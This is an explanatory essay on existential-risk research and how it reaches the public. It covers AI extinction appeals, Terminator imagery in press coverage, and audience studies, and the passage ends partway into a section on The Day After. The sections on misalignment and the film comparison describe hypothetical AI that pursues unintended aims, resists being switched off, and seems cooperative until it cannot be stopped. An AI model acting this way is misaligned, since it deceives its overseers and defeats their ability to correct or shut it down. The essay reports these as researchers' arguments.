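# Ethics and public communication of existential-risk research

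## What is existential-risk research, and when has the public noticed it?

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Philosophers, astronomers, biologists and computer scientists in the field study hazards ranging from asteroid impacts and nuclear war to engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). The organised field is about 25 years old, but the public noticed it more recently, in large part because hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement in spring 2023 that named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Both the researchers who believe such a danger exists and the people who doubt them have to decide what to say about it publicly.

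### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how widely a risk affects people, and it can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly it affects each of them, and it can be endurable, meaning that victims can recover, or terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. The definition doesn't depend on probability, so a very unlikely hazard can still be existential.

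Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for any risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe that killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, but within a few decades more people were alive than before it. An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, the size that scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs, could leave no survivors. The same kind of hazard may be existential in one case and not in another. Bostrom thought that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential, but that a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be.

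An existential catastrophe could be human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only when the universe runs down, so extinction must count as a catastrophe only if it comes too early.

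Some critics reject the whole scheme. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide falls outside existential risk by definition, because it destroys one people while the species survives. Bostrom had written that endurable does not mean acceptable, but he had also called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Because he meant his classification to guide where effort should go, it does rank harms, and the critics are right to treat it as more than a set of categories.

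### The hazards and the evidence

Bostrom listed ways humanity could end suddenly, roughly from most to least probable, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. His list began with the deliberate misuse of self-replicating microscopic machines, followed by nuclear war, badly programmed AI, engineered viruses, accidents in physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, named nuclear war, climate change, the loss of species, biotechnology and AI.

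None of these has ever ended humanity, which leaves researchers without the thing most risk assessment starts from, a record of past cases. Existential risk, as Bostrom told Global Policy, "has never happened in all of human history". The clean record is also less comforting than it looks, since people can only ever find themselves in a world where extinction has not yet occurred. So researchers use substitutes:

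- Models. Nobody can run a nuclear war as an experiment, so climate scientists simulate how far soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, the effect they call nuclear winter.
- Analogies. Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected, and half of those that had been vaccinated. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.
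- Near misses. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions false alarms of nuclear attack that began when someone loaded the wrong training tape into a computer, or when observers took a flock of geese for missiles.
- Expert judgement. For AI this carries much of the weight, and on the question of when machines might match people in general ability Ó hÉigeartaigh's summary was that ten experts would give ten answers.

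Estimates of existential risks are not equally well supported. Bostrom could cite an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, which describes a physical process that has occurred many times. An estimate of the danger from a machine nobody has built rests on argument. The public hears both described as "risks", often in the same sentence.

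Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the probability that matters for a decision is the one people can reasonably assign with the knowledge they have. On this view, a warning can be sound when it is given even if the danger turns out never to have existed.

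### Why a dangerous machine need not be malicious

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A machine that excels at only one task does not qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. A general system would take on unfamiliar problems and choose its own steps towards a wide range of goals, and a superintelligent one would do this better than the people who made it. Researchers who take the prospect seriously see no reason why AI should stop at human ability. They add that such a system need not resemble a human mind, just as an aeroplane need not work like a bird, so predicting its behaviour from what a person would do may fail.

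Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the questioner in the process. The example is extreme, but the reasoning behind it is short. A capable system is useful because it finds its own means to an end, and its makers cannot list in advance every means they would forbid. Some effective means will therefore have consequences they never considered. As the system becomes more capable, those consequences grow and it becomes harder for anyone to intervene. Ó hÉigeartaigh compares the machine with humanity, which has driven other species to extinction without hating them. The argument requires a system with great power and somewhat wrong aims, but the system need not be hateful or conscious. Sceptics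 usually question whether anyone will build such a system.

### Institutions and waves of attention

Scientists were warning the public about human extinction well before the field had a name. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto on nuclear war. The modern field developed in universities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024; the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Non-profit organisations that campaign as well as fund or conduct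 research emerged in the same period and organised the best-known public appeals.

Press and public attention has come in waves, most of them about AI:

- 2012: The founding of the Cambridge centre drew newspaper coverage, some of it under the label "Terminator studies".
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that advanced AI could escape human control. In January 2015 research leaders from several countries followed with an open letter that called for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial.
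- 2023: Two public appeals appeared within ten weeks of each other. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and the second was a single sentence about extinction.
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it; its count of signatures has reached 134,015.
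- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported that month. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### The pause letter

The letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest language model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not seek to halt AI research in general or products already on sale. The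 letter does not use the word "extinction". It comes closest in two questions, one about nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and one about losing control of civilisation, which appear alongside questions about propaganda and jobs.

Fortune (2023) led its report with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and counted more than 1,100 signatories. Others included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The institute had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later more than 31,000. Some early signatures were forged, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to a Vice report cited in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying names.

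The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the first paper in its footnotes, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She and her co-authors also published a reply through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation. They endorsed some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them. They also said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The second claim is too sweeping, because the letter does mention machine-made propaganda, though as a question about what society should allow and without naming anyone responsible.

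People who signed the letter did not always agree with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 of those who replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". People signed to draw the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. The study is a course paper that was not peer reviewed, its sample is small and self-selected, and its figure of 50,000 signatures is well above the Future of Life Institute's own. Still, it is good evidence that a long list of signatories cannot be treated as a poll of experts on extinction.

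### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who also won a Turing Award, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. None of the three company heads is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for the pause letter.

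The statement was deliberately brief. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might overcome this. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. But a sentence that so many people could sign had to leave out a great deal, including any probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. An executive could therefore sign it and continue developing AI. The Los Angeles Times asked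 in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the dispute over these appeals confuses three questions: whether a risk is real, whether the public should hear about it, and how it should be presented. Scientific evidence can help answer the first but can't settle the other two. The mousepox result was real, but whether the researchers should have published it is still debatable. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was mistaken, but we can still ask whether people outside a secret weapons project had a right to know that physicists were checking. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that AI may become dangerous, but he also thinks the *Terminator* films are entirely unrealistic and cause a great deal of worry, so he accepts the risk while objecting to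 how it is presented. Mitchell and her co-authors dispute all three points, though their objection that the pause letter omits exploited workers would still apply even if the danger from superintelligence were real.

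## Why does the press illustrate this research with killer robots?

Picture editors often illustrate stories about existential risk with images from *The Terminator*, because nobody can photograph a future AI system that destroys humanity. In the 1984 film, a military computer system called Skynet tries to exterminate people with armed robots in human form. Readers who see these images can tell at a glance what the story is about, but they get the wrong idea of what most researchers fear. Many newspapers used such images in November 2012, when they covered the plan for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

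### From press release to "Terminator centre"

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* that Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn were planning a centre to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. These ranged from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". Within two days many newspapers had described the proposed centre as a place for studying robots.

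Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected six of the headlines in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post he wrote for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that winter. One was "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University". In another, the British technology site The Register told readers they were "more likely to die from robots than cancer". That claim came from a remark by Tallinn. In the University of Cambridge's release, Price recalled Tallinn telling him that "in his pessimistic moments" he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The headline left out the qualification about pessimistic moments and applied Tallinn's remark about himself to readers.

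The Sun called the project "Terminator studies". Fox News reprinted the Sun's report as *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* (now dated 2015), and both of its pictures come from Orion Pictures, the studio behind the first Terminator film. The reporter opened by saying scientists would study "threats posed to humanity by robots", then listed four threats, three of which don't involve robots: climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Further down, the reporter quoted Price's worry about machines "simply indifferent to us". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) also has the film in the headline, and Price's point that the machines need not be malicious appears only near the end. Reporters often quoted the founders accurately, but Skynet, the machine intelligence in the films, sets out to kill, so a reader who saw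 only the headline and the picture would have come away with nearly the opposite of what Price meant.

Some coverage was calmer. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, asked whether computers might take over the world or whether that was "just the stuff of science fiction", then reported the plan plainly. Satherley (2012), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, opened with the plot of the film. The nearest thing to a count is in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, where one participant checked 16 news stories. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist had no Terminator picture and no reference to the films' star or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The proportions are rough,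 because the sample was the 16 stories that forum members had linked to, out of at least 119 sources on Google News, but they show that Sandberg exaggerated when he wrote that red-eyed robot heads "invariably" accompanied the headlines.

### How Martin Rees answered

Rees ranked the dangers differently from the newspapers. In the Guardian he described existential risks briefly and without science fiction, and gave more space to hazards other than AI, but an editor put the Terminator in the heading. In the Sun's report he complained that people "fret unduly" about train crashes and carcinogens in food while denying improbable events with enormous consequences.

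On the radio programme *On the Media* (transcript published by WNYC Studios), Brooke Gladstone introduced Rees with a clip from the film. Rees listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change, then added that "perhaps" computer networks would develop minds of their own. He said he hoped the probability of a runaway computer was zero, but he didn't know. Gladstone admitted that journalists love stories about imminent destruction, and Rees replied that pictures of the Terminator had supplied "all the ingredients of a good story". He did not sound offended, and the "generally positive response" to a big newspaper article had amazed him. He agreed with Gladstone that a disaster's likelihood hardly affects how much coverage it gets. He said the risks that most appeal to journalists may be the least probable, and gave this as a reason to employ academics who could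 work out which risks deserve attention.

### Four ways for an idea to seem silly

Sandberg was less relaxed. He worked in the field that the newspapers were making fun of, so he had a stake in the matter, but his explanation does not depend on AI being dangerous. He argued that people decide whether a claim deserves thought from its surface features, before they consider the evidence. He called this the silliness heuristic, and divided silliness into four kinds:

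- Epistemic silliness: the claim seems absurd, obviously false or wildly improbable, or too few credible experts support it. One reader of Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* objected that AI was the threat least likely to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist".
- Practical silliness: the claim would change nothing in the listener's life, whether it is true or false.
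- Social silliness: taking the claim seriously would make the listener look foolish or associate them with people of low status. In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes congratulated the centre's founders on being willing to look sillier than he did.
- Political silliness: discussing the claim seems harmful to the community, few people support it, or it offends something they hold sacred.

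One reader asked under the post whether Sandberg's category differed from the "absurdity heuristic", an existing term for dismissing what seems bizarre. Sandberg's category is wider, because people who find an idea plausible may still avoid it for fear of embarrassment. Silliness also spreads by association, so a serious paper on machine goals seems ridiculous when it appears beside a picture of a metal skull.

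Sandberg conceded that the habit filters out a lot of nonsense. If someone proposed a study of the global risk from summoning demons, most people would refuse to spend an hour on it, and he did not think they were wrong. His objection was that intuitions about what is absurd come from past experience, which does not include future technology. If astronomers disagreed about the odds of an asteroid hitting the Earth, most people would want them to settle the disagreement, even if the odds were low. Experts also disagree about AI, but many people dismiss the risk as absurd before they learn of the disagreement.

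Sandberg proposed that the effort anyone spends checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort the check could save. The weakness of this rule is that anyone can raise the stakes by adding human extinction to a story. One commenter on the post considered a cut-off of one in seven billion per year, at which a risk to everyone alive amounts to about one expected death a year, but doubted that it would hold. If future generations count as well, much smaller probabilities might matter. It is also hard to show that a risk is so small. An argument that is 99.9 per cent reliable still has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, so ruling out a risk at the one-in-seven-billion level takes three or four independent arguments of that quality. The rule therefore supports an initial check of strange claims but gives no clear point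 at which to stop.

### How a picture becomes the standard picture

Sandberg described a loop with four steps. Journalists report whatever attracts attention, and the contrast of staid old Cambridge investigating a robot uprising does. They illustrate the story with familiar images, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is different. Other outlets then copy the story and distort it further. Finally, the public, including the next journalist to cover the subject, forms its impression from the result.

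The geographer Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues had published a more general theory in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1988 to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor can cause great public concern and large economic effects. In their social amplification of risk framework, news of a hazard passes through a series of "stations", which may be scientists, press offices, reporters, campaigners or neighbours. Each station passes on only part of what it receives, and strengthens or weakens that part. How people respond depends largely on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatically they tell it, and what its words and images bring to mind. Their responses can have effects far from the original hazard, such as lost sales, new regulation or distrust of a whole industry, and news of those effects can start the process again.

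The 2012 coverage began with a research proposal, since no machine had hurt anybody. Cambridge's press office emphasized AI before any newspaper did. Its release opened with I. J. Good, a mathematician who predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965, and mentioned that he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. British newspapers replaced *2001* with a more violent film, *The Terminator*. The Daily Mail's version reached India through news agencies, appearing in Millennium Post as *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012). Higher Ed Dive, an American trade site for universities, quoted the same opening line that Fox had carried.

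The phrase "four greatest threats" to humanity makes the copying easy to follow. It appears in the Fox, Millennium Post, Slashdot, Satherley and SiliconANGLE reports, but not in the university's release. Outlets copied the phrase more consistently than the list of threats. Most that named the four gave AI, climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology, but SiliconANGLE gave artificial life, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change.

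The framework fits the spread of the story well, but it is less useful for judging whether the press exaggerated the danger. That judgment requires a reliable estimate to compare the coverage with, and there was none for superintelligence. The word "amplification" can also mislead here, because the coverage made far more people aware of the centre but, if Sandberg was right, also made them less inclined to take its work seriously.

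### What a researcher can do about it

Sandberg considered four ways for researchers to avoid ridicule and found a drawback in each. One is to be dull, but while the press won't illustrate a project on "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" with robots, the project won't interest the public, officials or funders either. Another is to speak only to powerful people, but education and status don't protect anyone from the heuristic, and important people often have more to lose by looking foolish.

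Hiding the radical parts of the work is more tempting, but Sandberg thought it was corrupting. Researchers who do this avoid unexpected results, which are the most valuable ones. They soon also try to quiet colleagues who speak more freely, or say that those colleagues don't do proper research.

He preferred a gradual approach, in which a researcher first shows sound judgement on ordinary questions, then leads the audience by reasonable steps to a conclusion it would once have laughed at. Rees tried a short version on the radio, comparing the centre's work to insuring a house that one doesn't expect to burn down. But the full method is too long for a soundbite, and Sandberg warned that it could take a lifetime or more, a serious drawback for anyone who expects the danger sooner.

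### Was the ridicule worth having?

Some people in the field welcomed the coverage, even when it featured robots. In the LessWrong thread, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, who gave his name as Sean, said the centre had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. He disliked the Sunday Times article but thought that "even the term getting out there is a positive". Another participant defended the Terminator film as a starting point. His conversations usually began with it and moved through drones and Skynet to general AI, and people could stop when they lost interest. On this view, a familiar image attracts readers who would ignore an accurate but dull one.

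The evidence for this is thin, and most of it comes from people who were already pleased. The coverage did spread the centre's name, with 119 sources in two days, but nobody appears to have surveyed readers to find out whether they took the subject more seriously afterwards. Price hoped to move the subject into "the respectable scientific community", and had warned in the university's release that it was an additional danger if such risks stayed outside serious study for "sociological reasons". Amusing readers doesn't obviously help with that. Three years later, the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a new AI research centre, but nothing connects the grant to the headlines.

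The 2023 extinction statement shows that ridicule had not permanently kept the subject from being taken seriously, which counts against the gloomiest reading of Sandberg's argument. But it also fits his preferred remedy, since by then researchers had spent a decade building their case through books, conferences and open letters. At most, the 2012 episode supports the claim that mockery can bring recognition with little effort, and it gives no reason to think that mockery also leads people to believe the research.

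### Newer pictures of AI

Most AI news is not about existential risk, and much of it is not about danger. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that 19.1 per cent of a sample of 91,930 English-language articles on AI discussed or mentioned negative impacts. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated January 2022 to October 2024, and used a language model to identify the harms and sort them into categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious use. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified,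 partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news. Still, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, cites a news analysis that identified existential risk as one of four main narratives.

Robots have become less common in pictures accompanying AI articles in at least part of the press. In six serious German newspapers and magazines, robots made up 16 per cent of the objects shown in such pictures in 2019, and 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent, while people, usually those the article was about, accounted for 44 and then 45 per cent. Three trained coders classified the 818 images, from 589 articles, by hand. Nearly all the robots in the later period looked human, but only 8 per cent of articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had a robot picture.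 The change may have come about because ChatGPT gave editors something real to show. The German figures cover AI news of every kind, so we cannot tell from them whether stories about extinction are still illustrated with killer robots.

Some researchers want editors to drop the robots. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute objects to a "one-size-fits-all sci-fi fantasy" that appears even when the technology has nothing to do with robots. The project Better Images of AI offers alternatives that anyone may reuse with credit. Wodecki's *AI's image problem* shows one of them, a collage of mirrors reflecting human figures as a reminder that the data behind AI comes from people. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* cites a survey in which 25 per cent of the British public defined AI as robots, and attributes this partly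 to media images. That is plausible, but the survey result alone can't separate the influence of news pictures from that of films.

These reformers and the Cambridge founders object to the same picture for different reasons. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* rejects the humanoid robot because it hides that AI is a tool without agency, while Price objected to the robot's malice because the machine he feared would act on its own but be indifferent to people. A collage about human data suits an article on biased software, but it would misrepresent Price's concern about as badly as the Terminator did, so an editor with a story about extinction still has no obvious picture to use.

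## How do stories about rogue machines shape what people expect?

In 2012 a picture editor could illustrate a story about a Cambridge research centre with a metal skull because readers already knew the plot that went with it. Some people who study AI or campaign about it believe films have frightened the public, while others believe films have made the danger seem absurd. Audience research gives limited support to both views. People readily borrow from films when they talk about machines, but there is little evidence that films change what they want governments to do.

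### The film plot and the researchers' argument

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors, who form an army and eventually defeat it. The researchers' argument also centers on people losing control of a machine more capable than they are, but most of the details differ.

| Feature | The film plot | The researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|
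| Consciousness | The trouble starts when the machine becomes self-aware | The machine only has to be good at reaching its aims, whether or not it is aware of anything |
| Motive | The machine sees humanity as an enemy | The machine pursues an aim its makers didn't quite intend, and people are in the way |
| Body | Armed robots in human form | None needed, since a system could act through computer networks, money and the people it persuades |
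| Conflict | A long war against an enemy everyone can see | Perhaps no visible conflict, because a capable system would have reason to seem cooperative until nobody could stop it |
| Ending | Humans win | Nothing guarantees a contest, or a second attempt after a failure |

The Terminator films portray a machine's motives more realistically than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. Researchers would expect even a machine with no feelings to resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The 1983 thriller *WarGames* is even closer to the researchers' argument, because its military computer has nothing against anyone and nearly starts a nuclear war while trying to win what it treats as a game.

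Experts seriously disagree about the last two rows of the table. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into separate premises. They compared, among others, Yann LeCun, who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence permanently.

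LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects advances in AI to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting and decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any system that tries to manipulate them, which would block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. He argues that no guarantee could hold for a system that rewrites itself, and that extinction leaves no chance to learn from the mistake.

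Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and Koçak and colleagues found that they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's position is a sober version of the film's ending, in which the defenders have good machines too. A filmgoer who expects humans to win may turn out to be right, but the film is not evidence for this, because its humans win to serve the plot.

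### Whether the comparison helps

Many researchers avoid mentioning the films because they fear ridicule, for the reasons Sandberg gave. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they warn that heroes and killer robots make audiences think an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains, not in a policy debate. The comparison with films could also falsely reassure people, because someone who has learned to fear conscious, hateful machines with guns may see nothing to fear in a polite program that runs in a data centre.

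The argument for comparing AI risk to *Terminator* is that the comparison is roughly accurate. *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, an essay posted in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, argues that researchers confuse people by denying the resemblance. Researchers do fear that a powerful AI system will act against humanity, and a listener who hears that the danger is "nothing like *Terminator*" may think they mean something milder. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree, granting that films have given the public familiar reference points for imagining a loss of control and that the drama conveys why it would matter morally.

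Both sides argue mostly from what seems plausible. But a researcher can accept part of the film and reject the rest, explaining in a few sentences that people might lose control of machines, though probably not in the way the film shows. A researcher who flatly denies the whole story also rejects the one part of the argument that the audience already understood.

### Cultivation theory

The usual explanation of how fiction might change beliefs is cultivation theory, which the American communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s. He proposed that people who watch television for years come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen. The influence comes from repetition over thousands of hours, so no single programme has to persuade anybody.

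Gerbner and his colleagues first recorded what television showed, such as how often characters encountered violence. They then asked viewers questions such as how likely a person is to be involved in violence in a given week. Each question had two possible answers, one closer to television and one closer to official statistics. Heavy viewers chose the television answer more often than light viewers did.

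Heavy and light television viewers usually differ only slightly in their beliefs. Reviews put the average correlation between viewing and beliefs at about 0.1, so viewing accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between people. Television may not cause even this small difference. Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in age, income, education and where they live. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the American survey data in 1980 and allowed for several of these differences at once, most of the relationship disappeared. Fearful people may also prefer to stay in and watch television.

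If Gerbner's cultivation theory holds for AI, people who have seen many films about rogue machines should be more likely to expect real machines to go rogue. Researchers can test that, but they can't show that heavy viewers are mistaken, as Gerbner did with crime, because there are no statistics on superintelligence to compare with viewers' expectations.

For AI, the nearest thing to Gerbner's first step comes from two researchers at the Cambridge centre that the Leverhulme Trust funded. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

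- Immortality: AI lets people live much longer. The fear is inhumanity, in which they lose their identity along the way.
- Ease: machines do the work. The fear is obsolescence, in which nobody needs people any more.
- Gratification: AI fulfils every desire. The fear is alienation, in which people no longer need each other.
- Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others. The fear is uprising, in which that power turns against them.

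Control links each hope to its paired fear. People would welcome a weapon clever enough to defeat any enemy only while they could control it, and the *Terminator* plot shows the hope of dominance failing when that control is lost. A catalogue of stories can't establish what audiences believe, so the two researchers used a survey to find out.

### What people in Britain expected

For *Scary Robots*, published before ChatGPT existed, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 members of an online panel in the United Kingdom about the eight ideas and weighted the answers to match the population. Their survey is the source of the claim that a quarter of the British public defines AI as robots, which is a little too strong. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots, while 42 per cent described computers doing things like learning or making decisions. Without prompting,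 7.7 per cent expressed anxiety, some in a single word such as "creepy".

About 44 per cent of respondents had come across the idea of an uprising in the media or in conversation. Only obsolescence (55 per cent) and ease (53 per cent) were more widely known. The idea of an uprising worried 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent, and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true, while 16 per cent thought it unlikely. Between 20 and 23 per cent of each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime.

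The statement behind those figures was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention robots, hatred or war. It is closer to the researchers' argument than to the plot of *The Terminator*, and someone could agree with it after watching the film, reading Bostrom or losing to a chess program. The figures therefore don't show that nearly a third of the country expected a machine uprising like the one in the film.

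The survey also can't show where the belief came from. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI; six named *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother's love, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered the number too small to support any conclusion. They were also surprised that people with less education and income were less likely to know the uprising idea (39 per cent, against 47 per cent of the better off), given how often tabloid newspapers print pictures of the Terminator. If exposure to such images simply spread the idea, the gap should probably run the other way.

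### An experiment with killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction films affect people's views on banning weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare people. Writing for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter say they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind.

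Neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the campaign's name did not change support for a ban. In her view, people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening, not because of what campaigners call them.

The one exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had first answered the questions about films. The evidence that question order affected their opposition is stronger than the evidence that watching films did, because the researchers controlled the order but not how many films anyone had watched. Fans may have taken their opposition from films, or they may already have been thinking hard about machines and war. The result holds only for the keenest fans, and Young and Carpenter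 give no figure for its size in their summary.

The survey found no overall effect, but with about 500 people in each half, it could easily have missed a shift of five percentage points. The experiment also hardly tests cultivation theory, because a question about films is a much weaker stimulus than a film, let alone a lifetime of them. Still, the result counts against the accusation that the words "killer robots" created the opposition.

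### What The Day After did to its audience

The most thoroughly studied film about a catastrophe on this scale is *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war rather than rogue machines, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. In the film, a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and radiation slowly kills the survivors. Between 80 and 100 million people watched. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons had organised viewing parties and hoped the film would win converts, while conservatives predicted hysteria. Doctors kept appointments free for distressed viewers.

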